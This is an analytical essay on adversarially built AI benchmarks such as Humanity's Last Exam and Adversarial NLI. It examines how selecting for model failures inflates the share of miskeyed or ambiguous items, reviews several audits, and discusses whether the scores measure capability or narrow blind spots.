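The simplest response is to leave the target models out of the ranking, which removes the most obvious unfairness without requiring new questions. Phang and colleagues advise against using target models to measure how difficult an adversarial dataset is. But the targets are often the best models available, so the ranking would omit the models readers most want to compare.

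Excluding only the target model also leaves the ranking unfair to related models. In the Leipzig data, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48% on the questions Claude Opus 5 failed, while the almost equally good GPT-6 Sol scores 72%. Excluding the whole model family would be safer, but models from different developers can also share training data, and outsiders may not know which ones do.

New models eventually replace the targets and don't necessarily inherit much of their handicap. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Gemini 3 scored about ten times as high as Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the targets. But a difference of two or three points between Gemini 3 and a model from a developer whose models weren't targets would be hard to interpret.

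## Are the surviving items hard, or are they faulty?

Selecting items that a model fails also selects items with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Better target models make fewer real mistakes, so wrong reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent failures.

### How a few wrong keys become many

Suppose 3% of a pool of 1,000 candidate items are miskeyed, meaning that the reference answer is wrong. The target model answers 90% of the sound items correctly. It fails the other 97 sound items and practically all 30 miskeyed ones, because it could match a wrong key only by making the same mistake as the writer. A benchmark that keeps only the failed items then has about 127 items, and about 24% of them are miskeyed. Even a perfect model could score only about 76% on it.

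With a target model that answers 98% of the sound items correctly, only about 19 sound items remain alongside the same 30 miskeyed ones. The miskeyed share is now 61%, although the writers were just as careful. In general,

miskeyed share = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

where e is the share of the pool that is miskeyed and a is the model's accuracy on sound items. Cutting the writers' error rate to 1% would still leave 34% of the accepted items miskeyed at 98% accuracy.

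Using several target models can make this worse, because requiring every model to fail removes most of the sound items that a single model would fail but almost none of the miskeyed ones. If each of five models answers 90% of the sound items correctly, but all five fail on only 2% of them, the requirement brings the miskeyed share back to 61%.

Each revision may introduce a new mistake. Suppose each version has a 3% chance of a wrong key, the model answers 98% of sound versions correctly, and writers stop after ten versions. Out of 100 questions, the model eventually fails about 40, and 24 of those have a wrong key. In most other settings, a writer who disagreed with a strong solver would recheck the answer, but here the writer is hoping for disagreement and so has less reason to recheck.

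Validation reduces these figures, but validators have many miskeyed items to catch. If they catch four out of five and keep every sound item, the original 24% falls to 6%, and the 61% falls to 24%.

The same reasoning applies roughly to Humanity's Last Exam, where about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts got past the models. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of these got through, they would make up 16% of the 13,000. So the finished exam could have a fault rate that high even if its writers were careful. But reviewers then rejected most of the 13,000, probably including some with wrong keys, so the rate among the attempts may have been higher than 3%.

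### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the exam's chemistry and biology questions when it tried its software on them. It then investigated the text-only questions in those subjects with a team of experts. In July 2025 it reported that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The figure came from both human review and AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

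One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The benchmark's answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials but not ampoules, and an independent expert agreed that the ampoule should be used immediately. If they are right, the benchmark marks a model wrong for giving the correct answer.

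A question about snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, is harder to settle. It asks which of several foods observers have recorded the adults eating, and the official answer is nectar. The question's writer cites several papers and rules out three options because they have New Zealand names and no snakeflies live in New Zealand. FutureHouse could find no record of the adults eating nectar. A study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and their relatives found aphids and sometimes pollen. FutureHouse may have missed a paper, but ruling out those three options also leaves fungus as a possible answer.

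FutureHouse blamed the exam's incentives. Writers had to find questions that the models failed, while reviewers did not have to check a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse believes this produced many "gotcha" questions that confused even the people who wrote and reviewed them. The error calculation makes this explanation plausible. But expert questions are easy to get wrong anyway, so testing the explanation would require auditing equally difficult questions chosen without regard to whether models failed them.

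Phan and colleagues had already invited the public to report errors. They closed that programme in March 2025, removed the errors that people had correctly reported, and settled on the final 2,500 questions in April. FutureHouse published its findings three months later, so public reporting had presumably missed many of the problems.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes the organisers' own audits. They recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the student and the question's writer discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then looked for similar problems elsewhere in the exam, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounded numbers, and removed or revised those questions. A second audit of another 200 questions led to an estimated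 disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 10% to 20%.

After FutureHouse's report, the organisers had several reviewers check a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. When they instead counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

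Neither way of counting is clearly right. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently of one another, at least one will object to 14%. Discussion can remove these false alarms. The organisers say one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. But reviewers may also give way to a writer who knows the subject better and wants to keep the question. The organisers add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm from published work. Such an answer may well be correct, but when a model disagrees with it, other researchers have no good way to tell whether the model or the writer is wrong.

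The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), rechecked all 2,500 questions. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the writer's explanation separately, and several AI models attempted each question up to eight times. In-house experts then accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound, and 668 questions passed unchanged.

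If a question seemed fixable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain because the team could not determine whether they were valid.

The team revised 1,143 questions, or 46% of the exam, but many of these had a fault only in the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. We can estimate the share of questions whose wording or answer changed from the change in scores. On text-only questions with such changes, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points. On the whole text-only exam, it rose by 9.95 points. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about 26% of the text-only exam (9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

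Some of those changes only fixed notation or unclear wording, so the share of wrong keys the team found is probably below 26%. Wrong answers made up 71% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. One medical question, for example, described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, but the correct location is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nuclei.

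| Audit | Questions | What counted as a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with peer-reviewed research | 29% |
| Organisers | Sample of 200 from the exam | Disagreement after discussion with the writer | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement using several reviewers | About 18% |
| Organisers | Same subjects | At least one reviewer objects | 25% |
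| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions in all subjects | The team changed the question or answer | About 26%, calculated from scores |

Much of the gap between 15% and 29% comes from the choice of subjects and the rule for counting objections. The audits also covered different versions of the exam and used different evidence. In one audit, a missing citation might count against an answer, while in another the writer could defend the answer from experience. The true share of wrong answer keys is therefore uncertain, but all the audits suggest it is large enough to matter when comparing good models.

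### What correcting the exam does to scores

All seven models in Zhai and colleagues' detailed results did better on the corrected exam. The gains ranged from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro (40.4% to 48.2%) to 11.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 (24.9% to 36.4%). On the questions with changed wording or answers, the models' scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%.

The paper interprets these gains as evidence that faults in the benchmark caused the earlier failures. That is probably true for many questions, but the size of the gains may be misleading. The team used the models' failures to identify suspicious questions, so we would expect low original scores in this group. It also used models to suggest corrections, which could have moved some answer keys towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which should limit the second problem. The corrections show no sign of favouring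 Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained 8.2 points.

The models ranked in the same order before and after the corrections, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking had been tied and ended 0.6 points apart. Wrong answer keys can therefore lower every score considerably without changing a ranking much. A ranking of models with closer scores would be less reliable.

Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, models must state how confident they are in each answer, so a model that is confident and correct appears badly calibrated if the key is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28. Fixing faulty questions also raised the models' confidence by about 2 to 11 points on average. Low confidence may therefore help to find unclear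 questions, although it could equally indicate a difficult one.

Researchers can now choose between several corrected versions. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of checked questions. HLE-Verified covers every subject and labels the questions that remain uncertain. The organisers, Phan and colleagues, update HLE-Rolling in response to feedback. In its 17 September version, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. Corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions tend to lower them, so a change in score between the original exam and HLE-Rolling is difficult to interpret.

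The organisers expect researchers to move to HLE-Rolling when models approach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the point at which faulty questions prevent further gains. With a fault rate of 15%, the ceiling would be a score of around 85%. But faults can account for a large share of failures well before then. If a model scores 53% and fails all the faulty questions, those questions make up about a third of its failures. At 75%, they would make up about 60%.

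### Questions with more than one defensible answer

A miskeyed question has a correct answer, so the writer can fix it by replacing the key. If a question is ambiguous, several answers are defensible, and the writer has to reword it, accept more than one answer or drop it.

Another question that FutureHouse criticised asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. This makes some sense because oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, but theory predicts that it is a solid, it may be too reactive to count as noble, and papers on the Earth's noble gases do not include it. A model may name a natural gas because it failed to detect the trick, rather than because it has less knowledge of chemistry.

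Even the auditors may treat ambiguity as error. One computer science question is about a method for speeding up language models, in which one model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them. Test-takers must say how often the second model accepts the proposals when the two models are identical. The original answer was a rate below 1, because a computer chip can produce slightly different numbers in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But someone who has run the method on real hardware could reasonably defend the original answer, so it would have been better to specify in the question whether it is about the theory or the hardware.

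Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem if it isn't clear how strong the evidence for an answer must be. The organisers say that some of their questions ask for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers sometimes looked for published proof instead. In the snakefly question, someone could choose nectar as the most plausible option and still find no evidence for it.

Ambiguity varies by subject. Of the mathematics questions that did not pass the first stage of the Alibaba audit, about 37% had wrong answers. The team was more often undecided in physics, engineering and the humanities, where they labelled about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers uncertain. This partly reflects the limits of the team's expertise, since they attempted corrections only in mathematics, the main sciences, medicine and computing. An uncertain label is therefore not evidence that a question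 is bad.

Human agreement fell in Phang and colleagues' filtering experiment, which suggests that selecting for failure increases the share of ambiguous questions. Writers can add to this effect if they see the model's answer before committing to an answer key, as players did in the game behind CommonsenseQA 2.0. For example, a player who asks whether a tomato is a vegetable can mark "yes" wrong because botanists call it a fruit, or "no" wrong because cooks treat it as a vegetable, and either key looks acceptable on its own.

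Adversarial NLI prevented this by fixing the label in advance, but its verifiers could still let vague sentences through. If only 40% of people agree with the writer's label, at least two out of three verifiers will agree with it 35% of the time. The sentence then counts as a confirmed model error, even though the model may have given the answer most people would give.

Humanity's Last Exam required writers to submit an answer with each attempt, so they could not wait for the models' responses and then choose a different answer. But it seems they could change the answer before the next attempt. A record of those changes would help reviewers find questions where this happened.

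### When the grader is wrong

Even if a question is sound and its answer key is correct, the verifier can reject a model's correct answer. Revision then stops, and the question moves forward as one the model failed. Accepting a wrong answer does less damage during writing because the writer normally revises the question and tries again. The process therefore tends to keep questions on which the verifier rejected correct answers.

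*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in an automatic system. One model tries to rewrite a mathematics problem without changing its meaning, the target model tries to solve it, and a grading model judges whether the meaning is unchanged and the answer is wrong. The process stops at the first failure or, in the standard setting, after 15 rewrites.

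To choose a grading model, the researchers asked three graduate-level annotators to check 150 failures reported by each candidate. A failure was valid if most of the annotators agreed that the problem's meaning was unchanged and the target model's answer was wrong. By this standard, 98.0% of the failures reported by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were valid (all but 3), compared with 90.7% for GPT-4o-mini (all but 14). The researchers chose the Qwen model, and in a further check, 117 of 120 failures were valid.

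Those results support the paper's finding that its target models had real weaknesses, but the 98% figure may not hold for a stronger target. Most of the experiments used small models that failed often. When a target rarely fails, the same grading mistakes make up a larger share of the reported failures, just as wrong answer keys do.

Hou and colleagues also compared two ways of grading 400 answers to the original problems. A rule that took the last number in the response as the answer rejected 6.6% of correct answers, while a grading model rejected 4.4%. If a target model got 950 out of 1,000 problems right, the rule would reject about 63 of its correct answers, compared with 50 real failures. More than half of the apparent failures would then be false. With the grading model, the share would be 46%.

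Repeated attempts increase the risk further. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one of 15 correct answers 26% of the time. A better target model doesn't prevent this, because these rejections happen even when every answer is correct.

Stricter grading instructions make wrong answers less likely to pass, but they also make false rejections more likely. For the published scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers instructed the grading model to compare each response only with the reference answer and not to solve the problem itself. It could allow a small margin in numerical answers, but had to reject a response for any inconsistency or ambiguity. These rules make grading more uniform, but they also count some doubtful matches as failures.

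If a grader rejects a correct answer during question revision, a better grader in the final evaluation can correct the mistake, but the same grader will probably repeat it. An incorrect answer key lowers the score under any competent grader.

### Checking an answer without seeing it first

In blind validation, the checker answers a question before seeing the writer's answer or explanation, which makes errors easier to catch. Suppose the writer of the library question overlooked the last Monday and gave the wrong answer, 15 April, explaining that three Mondays add three days. A checker who reads this explanation first will probably agree with it, while one who counts the days on a calendar is more likely to reach 16 April.

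Blind checking can also reveal ambiguity. If several capable people answer a question without seeing the writer's explanation and split between two answers, the wording may allow both. Checkers who see the explanation learn which interpretation the writer intended, so they may approve a question that only makes sense with information the model never receives.

Blind validation catches fewer wrong keys when they come from mistakes that many people make. Suppose one blind checker answers every item in the earlier benchmark, which had 30 miskeyed items and about 19 sound ones, and an item is kept only if the checker's answer matches the key. The checker gets 90% of the sound items right, so about 17 of them remain. If the wrong keys came from random slips that the checker repeats only 5% of the time, about 8% of the remaining items are miskeyed. If they came from misconceptions that 40% of checkers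 share, about 41% are miskeyed. Adding more checkers with the same training may not help much.

The writer's explanation is not a reliable guide to whether the answer is correct. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the first stage of Zhai and colleagues' audit, 66% had an invalid explanation but only about 37% had a wrong answer. A checker who relies on the explanation could reject a question with a correct key, or accept a wrong key because the argument for it is persuasive. None of the audits compared blind and open checks of the same questions, so we don't know how often either error happens.

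Blind checkers may fail to answer the hardest questions. Their disagreement with the key is then weak evidence that the key is wrong, and they may need the writer's explanation to make progress. If they record their own answers before reading it, there is still a record of where they disagreed with the key before the explanation could influence them.

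## Do the scores measure capability or blind spots?

Even after reviewers have removed the faulty questions, a score of 30% on one of these benchmarks is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability the benchmark is meant to test, or it may have that ability but fail because the question writers found its blind spots, which are narrow weaknesses that reveal little about the ability in general.

In the library example, the target model overlooked a fourth Monday when it added days for the Monday closures. If the model makes similar mistakes in most problems about opening days, the failure reflects a gap in its calendar reasoning. If it answers 48 out of 50 other such problems correctly, the writer has found a rare slip.

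These two readings of a low score lead to different predictions:

| Evidence | If the score reflects capability | If the score reflects blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Models not used in construction | Equally able models also do badly | They do much better than the target model |
| People | Those who know more about the subject do clearly better | People find the questions no harder than ordinary ones |
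| Unrevised questions on the same skill | The model also does badly on these | The model does well on these |
| Later models | Scores rise along with scores on other tests of the skill | Scores jump as soon as a model lacks the particular weakness |

None of these tests is decisive on its own. Models from different developers can share a blind spot, so failure by several models doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Human success is also ambiguous. In the Quizbowl project, players did at least as well on the new questions as on championship ones, so the extra difficulty was specific to machines. But the machines may still have lacked a broad ability that almost everyone has, such as recognising a familiar fact in unfamiliar words.

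### The skills that drop out

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting questions that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They want a model that clearly beats another on a benchmark to also beat it on any other reasonable test of the same task. This requires questions that cover the full range of skills involved. Keeping only the questions that a target model fails works against this, because it leaves out the skills that the model has already mastered.

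Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions about short passages. The target model correctly answers 98% of the 600 questions about people and dates, but only 70% of the 400 that compare quantities. It fails 12 questions about people and dates and 120 about quantities. If the benchmark consists of these failed questions, quantity questions make up 40% of the pool but 91% of the benchmark. If a later model's accuracy on people and dates dropped from 98% to 60%, its score would fall by 23 points on the pool but by fewer than 4 on the benchmark.

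Bowman and Dahl also worry that such a benchmark rewards developers for deliberately exploiting the ranking problem described earlier. A developer can reach the top by building a model that makes different errors from the target, even if it doesn't make fewer. One way would be to avoid all the data that the target learned from, so that the two models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Bowman and Dahl describe many ordinary benchmarks as repetitive, too easy and unreliably labelled, and want researchers to fix those faults directly. Doing so requires more test data as models improve. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but they note that detecting it takes about 100 times as much test data. The need for so much data is a large part of the appeal of selecting questions that models fail.

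### Could a competent person score zero?

Bowman extends the argument by applying the method to people. Suppose an accountant gets 95% of mental arithmetic problems right, and we save only the ones the accountant gets wrong. After 4,000 problems, we have a test of about 200 questions, on which the accountant scores 0%.

Nobody would conclude that the accountant can't do arithmetic. Bowman therefore calls a model's absolute score on such a test meaningless as a measure of its performance. The argument applies to anyone who sometimes makes a mistake or a debatable judgment.

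An accountant tested only on the 200 problems they got wrong out of 4,000 would score 0%. That score follows from the selection rule and would be the same for a much worse accountant. The number of problems needed to collect the failures does reflect ability, because someone who got only half the problems right would have produced 200 failures after about 400 problems. A project loses this information if it reports only the final score and not how many attempts its writers needed.

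The argument is weaker for someone whose mistakes did not determine the questions. Suppose a colleague who also gets 95% of ordinary problems right takes the 200-question test. If the accountant's errors were careless slips, the colleague should score about 95%. If the errors came from long multiplications that most people find difficult, the colleague might score 60% and a beginner 20%.

We could reasonably conclude from those last two scores that the colleague is better at long multiplication than the beginner, but not that the colleague can do only 60% of arithmetic. Similarly, if an AI model had no role in building the benchmark, its score is evidence about how it handles the selected questions, but not an estimate of how much of the subject it has mastered.

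Bowman discusses the practical harms of misreading low scores under the name "underclaiming". If companies that run AI systems find that researchers' reports of failure are unreliable, they may also ignore researchers' warnings about bias. Governments and researchers may start preparing too late for the effects of systems that work very well.

### Dynabench and the worst case

Kiela and colleagues, who built the Dynabench platform, defend adversarial collection by arguing that worst-case performance matters much more than average performance for models used in critical systems.

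Testing models on questions revised until models fail makes sense for some uses. People who post hate speech have a reason to reword a post until a filter lets it through, so the filter has to handle reworded posts as well as ordinary ones. But a student who asks a model for help with chemistry isn't looking for its weak spots, so the model's accuracy on typical chemistry questions is a better guide.

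Even for the hate speech filter, a fixed benchmark measures only how many stored attacks on an older model the new filter withstands. A real attacker would look for new ones, so the success rate of fresh attacks on the new filter comes closer to measuring the worst case. Kiela and colleagues propose the error rate in live interaction as a measure of progress. Bowman and Dahl accept a similar approach, suggesting periodic competitions that compare how hard it is to find failures in each of several models, alongside regular testing on conventional benchmarks.

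The two sides disagree more about using the collected questions as a test set than about adversarial testing in general. Kiela and colleagues themselves recommend combining the questions with non-adversarial data, preferably natural data, to capture both average and worst cases. They also advise evaluating models on every round and on good conventional test sets, because writers may concentrate on one weakness in the latest round and models may forget what they learned in earlier ones.

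Kiela and colleagues also suggest using several target models with different designs, but concede that this cannot account for models that don't exist yet. They assume that a varied group of good models can reasonably stand in for future ones, but say they can't guarantee it.

One of their own projects offers some support. Trained analysts wrote hate speech and harmless statements over four rounds, and the researchers retrained the target model after each round. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and outperformed the models that HateCheck's developers had tested. The analysts had evidently found weaknesses that also mattered outside the project. But HateCheck also consists of specially designed cases, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on ordinary posts.

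Bowman's objection also applies to another example from Kiela and colleagues. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI when it had only a few examples to learn from. They take this as evidence that models were still far from human performance. GPT-3 was not a target model, so its failures show that the difficulty extended beyond BERT and RoBERTa. But it was tested on sentences that those two models had already got wrong, so its score doesn't measure how far it was behind people on ordinary sentences.

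### What changes when writers have a model to beat

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested how the presence of a model affects the questions by comparing what similar people wrote about the same material with and without one. The researchers randomly assigned 741 online workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another language model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved.

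All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the beginning of a Wikipedia article. Workers were paid 75 cents per passage to write five questions and mark the answers in the text. Those writing against a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of seeing the model and being paid to defeat it.

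The researchers collected all the questions that fooled BERT. For each passage with such questions, they also took an equal number at random from everything the BERT group had written about it, and an equal number from the group with no model. The table shows how often two models, both trained on the same 23,100 ordinary questions, gave answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Questions | BERT (target) | RoBERTa (not a target) |
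|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from the original dataset | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Written with no model | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Written to fool BERT, successful ones only | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Most of RoBERTa's decline appeared even without adversarial writing. Its score was 41 points lower on the workers' questions than on the original ones when no model was involved. It lost another 4 points when the writers were trying to fool BERT, and 21 more when the researchers kept only the questions that did. The passages may explain part of the 41 points, since BERT had failed at least one question on each of them. Exact matching also counts an answer with one extra word as wrong. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore overstate the effect of adversarial writing.

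RoBERTa scored only 7.3% on the questions that BERT got wrong, so they were not hard only for BERT. With partial credit for overlapping words, the models scored almost the same, 17.1 for BERT and 16.7 for RoBERTa. But both models were trained on the same questions and may have learned the same faulty patterns. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so wrong reference answers may explain some of the shared failures.

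The questions changed in the way Bowman and Dahl feared. "When" questions made up 13% of those written with no model, 9% of the random selection written against BERT, and 4% of those that fooled it. Workers probably asked fewer of them because BERT was good at finding dates. "What" questions rose from 37% to 44% and 52% across the same three groups. In samples of 100, questions requiring numerical reasoning rose from 7 with no model to 18 in the random selection against BERT. There was no such rise against ELECTRA, with 9 compared with 10. These samples are small, but they suggest that the apparent weaknesses of AI can depend on which model the writers faced.

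Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on each set of questions. If the failed questions tested abilities that models generally lacked, training on them should have raised scores on all test sets. It did help on three adversarial test sets from an earlier project, where RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher after training on questions that BERT had answered incorrectly than after training on questions written without a model.

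On 12 other varied question sets, however, training on the questions written with no model usually worked better. It gave BERT significantly higher scores on nine of them, and on six the difference was more than ten points. On biomedical questions, for example, BERT scored 35.1% after this training and 23.5% after training on the questions written to fool a model. The main exception was DROP, which has many numerical questions and whose writers also worked against a model. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on DROP after training on the questions that fooled BERT, and 24.4% after training on those written with no model.

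Even when all the questions were written to fool a model, training on a random selection of them usually worked better than training only on the ones the model got wrong. The questions it got wrong evidently covered less of the task. However, a set that is too narrow for training can still be a fair test of the skills it covers, and adding the original training data made many of the differences smaller. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the method changes what a benchmark covers, but only indirect evidence about what its scores measure.

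### Questions that people can answer

If skilled people answer a question correctly and models don't, we can be more confident that the question is sound and that the models are missing something. Sung and colleagues based their measure, AdvScore, on this idea. Its formula, given earlier, starts with the difference between a skilled person's and a skilled model's chance of answering correctly. They estimate those chances with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together, based on which questions each person answered correctly.

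The version they use is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the answerer's skill, θ is the question's difficulty and γ is its discriminability, or how strongly success depends on skill. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Take a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discriminability of 2. A person with a skill of 1.5 has a 73% chance of getting it right, and a model with a skill of 0.5 has a 27% chance, so the difference is 46 points.

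The discriminability, γ, helps identify bad questions. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", for which Atlanta and Tbilisi are both correct. Matching the answer key is then mostly luck, so γ is close to zero. With γ at 0.1, the same person and model would have chances of 51% and 49%, and the question would add almost nothing to the score. A simple percentage of correct answers could not distinguish this question from a clear but difficult one.

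Sung and colleagues compared four adversarial datasets, using answers from people and ten language models released between 2020 and 2024:

| Dataset | Content | Skilled people's lead over skilled models | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 182 trivia questions from their own project | 17 points | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | The earlier Quizbowl questions | 9 points | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Statements to judge true or false | −5 points | −0.07 |
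| Bamboogle | Questions that combine two facts | −12 points | −0.21 |

FM2 and Bamboogle had become easier for the models than for the people. One Bamboogle question asks who directed the highest-grossing film. GPT-4 answered James Cameron, while the person quoted in the paper didn't know. A model that fails such a question may well have a weakness, but the dataset now has few questions that skilled people can answer and skilled models can't.

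The scores also fell over time. TrickMe had the highest score with 2020 models and then declined sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least, but the comparison favours it. Its writers worked in spring 2023, so most of its five-year history comes from models older than the questions, and only about a year comes from later models. The writers were working against fairly small models, but GPT-4 still failed some of their questions. When asked for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for, it answered "Russia", which is the right country but not the name of its president.

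AdvScore is better at comparing datasets than at finding blind spots in individual questions. It gives each answerer a single skill value for a whole dataset. If skilled people have a higher value than skilled models, the formula predicts a human lead on every question with positive discriminability. Sung and colleagues report that every AdvQA question has a positive score, but this largely follows from the people's higher overall skill, so it isn't separate evidence about each of the 182 questions. "Skilled" means above average within each group, so the 17-point lead is over the better models on average, not the best one.

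The failures in Humanity's First Exam illustrate that a weakness can be narrow but widespread. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a question about how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several developers get it wrong. If a model also miscounts objects in other pictures, it has a real gap in its visual ability, but this is not evidence about its knowledge of chemistry.

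### A harder problem or the same problem in disguise?

With many revised questions, it is unclear whether the task became harder or only harder to recognise. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) addresses this by keeping the underlying task the same. It starts with pairs of similar programming problems, one with a known efficient solution (in the class P) and one without (NP-complete).

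In one pair, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. With two colours, a program can quickly check whether this is possible, even for a large network. With three, every known method can become impractically slow as the network grows. A model that understands the problem should notice that the extra colour calls for a different approach.

The rewriting system changes the wording until all four target models have failed or ten rounds have passed. It might remove textbook terms, tell a real-world story or state limits indirectly. Automatic checks are meant to ensure that the answer and the type of problem stay the same. The researchers then tested 12 other models on the original problems and on the last rewritten version of each:

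| Problem type | Original wording | After rewriting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 86.0% | 56.4% | −29.6 points |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | −19.5 points |

None of the 12 models was a target, although some were close relatives of one, so the fall isn't just a weakness of the four targets. The problems didn't become computationally harder either, since the same algorithms still solve them. On a family of problems about finding groups of compatible items, accuracy on the P version fell from 99% to about 47%. Those models must have been able to write the required program, but they often failed to recognise that it was needed or to follow the new description.

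The accuracy gap between P and NP-complete problems narrowed from 24.6 to 14.5 points after rewriting. The paper suggests that part of the original gap reflected familiarity with textbook wording. But accuracy fell by about a third on both types (34% for P and 32% for NP-complete). If rewriting prevented a third of the correct solutions in each group, that alone would shrink the gap to about 16 points, so we can't infer much about familiarity from the narrowing alone.

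Whether the lower scores reflect capability depends on what we want to measure. Practical problems rarely specify which algorithm to use, so recognising the structure behind an unfamiliar description is a useful ability. But someone who wants to know whether models can design efficient algorithms would learn more from the scores on the original problems. The rewritten versions also require models to read long descriptions and handle awkward input formats. On the NP-complete problems, 44% of failed test cases were crashes. Nearly half of those crashes, or about a fifth of all failures, came from malformed or truncated code.

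Three student programmers checked 480 rewritten problems and judged that the rewriting had changed the task or introduced an error in 4.2% of them, too few to explain the fall in scores. The students did not solve the problems, so we don't know how much the new wording would slow down a human programmer. If people lost as much accuracy as the models did, it would be odd to call the difficulty an AI blind spot.

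### Humanity's Last Exam from 2025 to 2026

Phan and colleagues interpreted models' low scores on Humanity's Last Exam at its release as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts on academic questions. Scale AI describes the exam as giving "a precise measurement of model capability". Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That figure is hard to reconcile with the organisers' estimate that about 15% of the answers are disputable, unless the experts agree with many of the disputed answers.

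The target models initially scored below 10%. The leading score reached 38.3% in January 2026, and Gemini 3 Deep Think raised it to 48.4% by 12 February. By August, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, had measured Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. In early 2025, the organisers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, so progress was fast but slightly slower than that.

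Scores are higher when models can use tools, such as web search. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and 63.8% for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis scores Claude Fable 5 about 8 points lower. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that people often confuse scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions, and that the official leaderboard excludes tool use. A chart that combines these figures could show several points of progress that came only from differences in how the models were tested.

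Regression to the mean can explain very little of the overall rise in scores, because the target models still did badly when they answered the questions again. Blind spots specific to the target models are also a poor explanation. A model without those weaknesses should have scored much higher straight away, but Grok 2, which was not a target, did about as badly as the targets. Scores instead rose over a year and a half as models improved.

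Training towards the test is harder to rule out. The questions have been public since early 2025, and developers have a strong incentive to do well on such a prominent exam. They could train models on the exam questions or on many similar expert questions. The second approach might teach models useful knowledge, but it could also raise their exam scores more than their ability to help an expert.

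The wrong answer keys can be used to test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the official answers would do well even on questions where those answers were wrong. But the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' audit did badly under the original keys on the questions that the auditors later changed, and much better after the corrections. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation in those models, even though the audit used model failures to help find the faults. This test doesn't cover models released since then, and it can't detect training on similar questions.

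New questions are a more direct check. In cybersecurity, noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Training on the old material may not explain the whole difference, since the new version may be harder in other ways. But a gap that large is a reason not to assume that a model with a high score on a public test will do as well on new tasks. Results on the private questions from Humanity's Last Exam would help show how much this matters for that benchmark.

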